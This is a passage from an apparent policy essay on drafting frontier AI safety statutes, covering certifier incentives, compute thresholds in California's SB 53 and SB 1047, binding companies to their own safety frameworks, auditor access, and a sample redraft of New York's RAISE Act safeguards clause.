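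Certifiers may compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulations favoured securities with high ratings from approved agencies, and the banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies. Many mortgage securities with top ratings then collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", but they depend on the government noticing the leniency before a disaster exposes it. People injured by a wrongly certified developer would also lose their claim. A presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care would be safer than full immunity, since a victim could still rebut it with evidence that the certifier had missed something obvious.

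Another way to keep a rule current is to let an agency change the threshold. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology must send legislators recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the threshold stays at 10^26 until legislators change it.

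SB 1047 would have gone further by having an agency set the threshold by regulation from 2027. If the agency did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. That default is worth copying because it prevents a gap in the law while officials argue. The threshold could still become outdated, because an agency may lack the staff to update it or fear a lawsuit. If the agency does change the threshold, a developer newly covered by it will probably challenge the change. The agency is most likely to win if the statute clearly gives it the power to set the threshold and lists what it must consider.

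### Binding companies to their own promises

Self-written frameworks use the company's knowledge and let its rules change as fast as its models. They also turn an open standard into something a court can check. Their main weakness, already seen in SB 53, is that a company breaks the act by running only nine of the ten safety tests it promised, while a competitor that promised two and ran both does not.

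Weak promises carry legal risks too. Frameworks are public, so an injured person's lawyer can compare a thin one with other developers' frameworks and argue that the company fell short of normal practice. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, so the penalty alone gives a company little reason to weaken its policy. Lawyers' ordinary caution probably does more to weaken policies, because lawyers will suggest "we aim to" where engineers want to write "we will".

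Drafters can reduce the problem in several ways:

- set minimum requirements that every framework must meet;
- excuse a company that replaces a promised precaution with one at least as protective, and records why;
- delay any weakening of a framework until the company has published it;
- require the justification for a weakening to be reasonable.

The second measure matters most for ambitious companies, because it lets them promise a lot without having to keep using a test that turns out to be useless. California may soon adopt the first measure, a minimum standard. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Officials know less than developers about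 which precautions work, a problem that self-written policies avoid, so a minimum should cover only precautions that experts already agree on.

### Audits

An audit can show whether a company kept its promises before anyone sues. California legislators dropped audits from SB 53 but have since taken them up again. *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* (de Boer) reports that a new state registry of AI auditors doesn't have to be fully operational until January 2029. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

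A drafter has to specify what an auditor checks, because a company with a weak framework could pass a compliance audit and fail a safety review. California's registered auditors will assess compliance with state law, while the separate verification organisations described in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) will review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them.

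Companies can also limit what an auditor reveals. In the autumn of 2026, the research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material.

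That arrangement was voluntary, and Anthropic may well have had a good reason. But a state couldn't prove much with a report missing its best evidence. A judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document, as long as the document exists and the state knows to ask for it. An audit law should therefore require the auditor to keep its working papers and give the regulator an unredacted report, even if the public sees a shorter one.

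### Redrafting New York's safeguards clause

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A clause written with the courts in mind might read:

> (1) A covered developer shall take reasonable care, during testing and internal use as well as after release, to prevent its models from materially contributing to a critical harm. (2) Reasonable care includes, at a minimum: (a) testing each new model, before release and with its intended safeguards in place, for its ability to help novices and experts carry out the attacks listed in this act; (b) keeping any model that the developer is testing for hacking ability off the public internet; and (c) recording, before release, the serious risks that staff identified and the reasons for rejecting any precaution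 they considered. (3) A court shall judge the developer by what it knew or could reasonably have discovered at the time, and shall weigh the probability and severity of the harm against the burden of a precaution, including benefits lost to users. (4) The attorney general need not prove that a critical harm occurred or was more likely than not to occur. (5) If the attorney general proves that a specific precaution was available and would have materially reduced the risk, the developer must prove that omitting it was reasonable. Industry custom, an auditor's approval and compliance with the developer's own policy are relevant but not conclusive. (6) A covered developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and, together with its affiliates, spent more than $500 million on AI research and computing in the previous calendar year. The office may change either figure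 by regulation. (7) An injunction under this section shall name the steps that the developer must take.

The original clause mixed a duty of conduct with a ban on risk. The new clause requires "reasonable care", which makes it a duty of conduct and brings in the law of negligence. That wording should easily survive a vagueness challenge. The clause mentions testing and internal use because judges apply definitions literally, and a ban limited to "deployed" models would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

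The minimum steps are rules because developers will face those decisions with every model, and Kaplow's analysis favours rules for frequent decisions. Rules also let a judge find a violation without choosing between rival experts. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests useful criteria for wording like this. It should still work when companies relabel what they do, and experts should mostly agree on how it applies even when they disagree about what is dangerous. "Off the public internet" does well on both criteria. It will occasionally block a useful test, and a drafter could allow exceptions approved by an outside firm. The words "at a minimum" are there because courts often treat a list as complete.

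The written record gives the state evidence that would otherwise exist only in employees' memories, and it gives a careful developer some protection against hindsight. The instruction to judge the developer by what it could have known at the time is also meant to protect against hindsight, though the flood experiment suggests that it won't be enough by itself.

Courts would probably consider cost anyway, but a statute that tells them to weigh a precaution's costs against its benefits stops the state from arguing that every affordable precaution is compulsory, as it could if the statute required "feasible" precautions. It also makes the court consider the burden on legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions a filter would block. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that disaster was likely. Without that rule, developers will argue that a release that hurt nobody can't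 have been careless.

The burden of proof may matter more than the choice between a threshold and a standard, as it did in antitrust. Under the redraft, the state must name a precaution and show that it would have helped, as in workplace-safety cases, but doesn't have to prove the exact risk from a model. The developer, which has the records, must then explain why it didn't take that precaution. It can't win just by pointing to its competitors, its auditor or its own policy, because a judge might otherwise treat any of those as a safe harbour that legislators didn't intend.

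The definition of a covered developer uses spending instead of revenue, so that a rich laboratory with no sales has the same duties as its competitors. The lower compute threshold covers developers that train models efficiently, but excludes a bank that spends heavily on AI and trains no large models. Once a developer is covered, the duty applies to all "its models", so the state doesn't have to prove how much computation went into each one. The regulator's express power to change the figures should persuade a court that the regulator isn't inventing its own authority.

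The last sentence of the clause is there because of *LabMD*, in which the court threw out an order that required only reasonable security.
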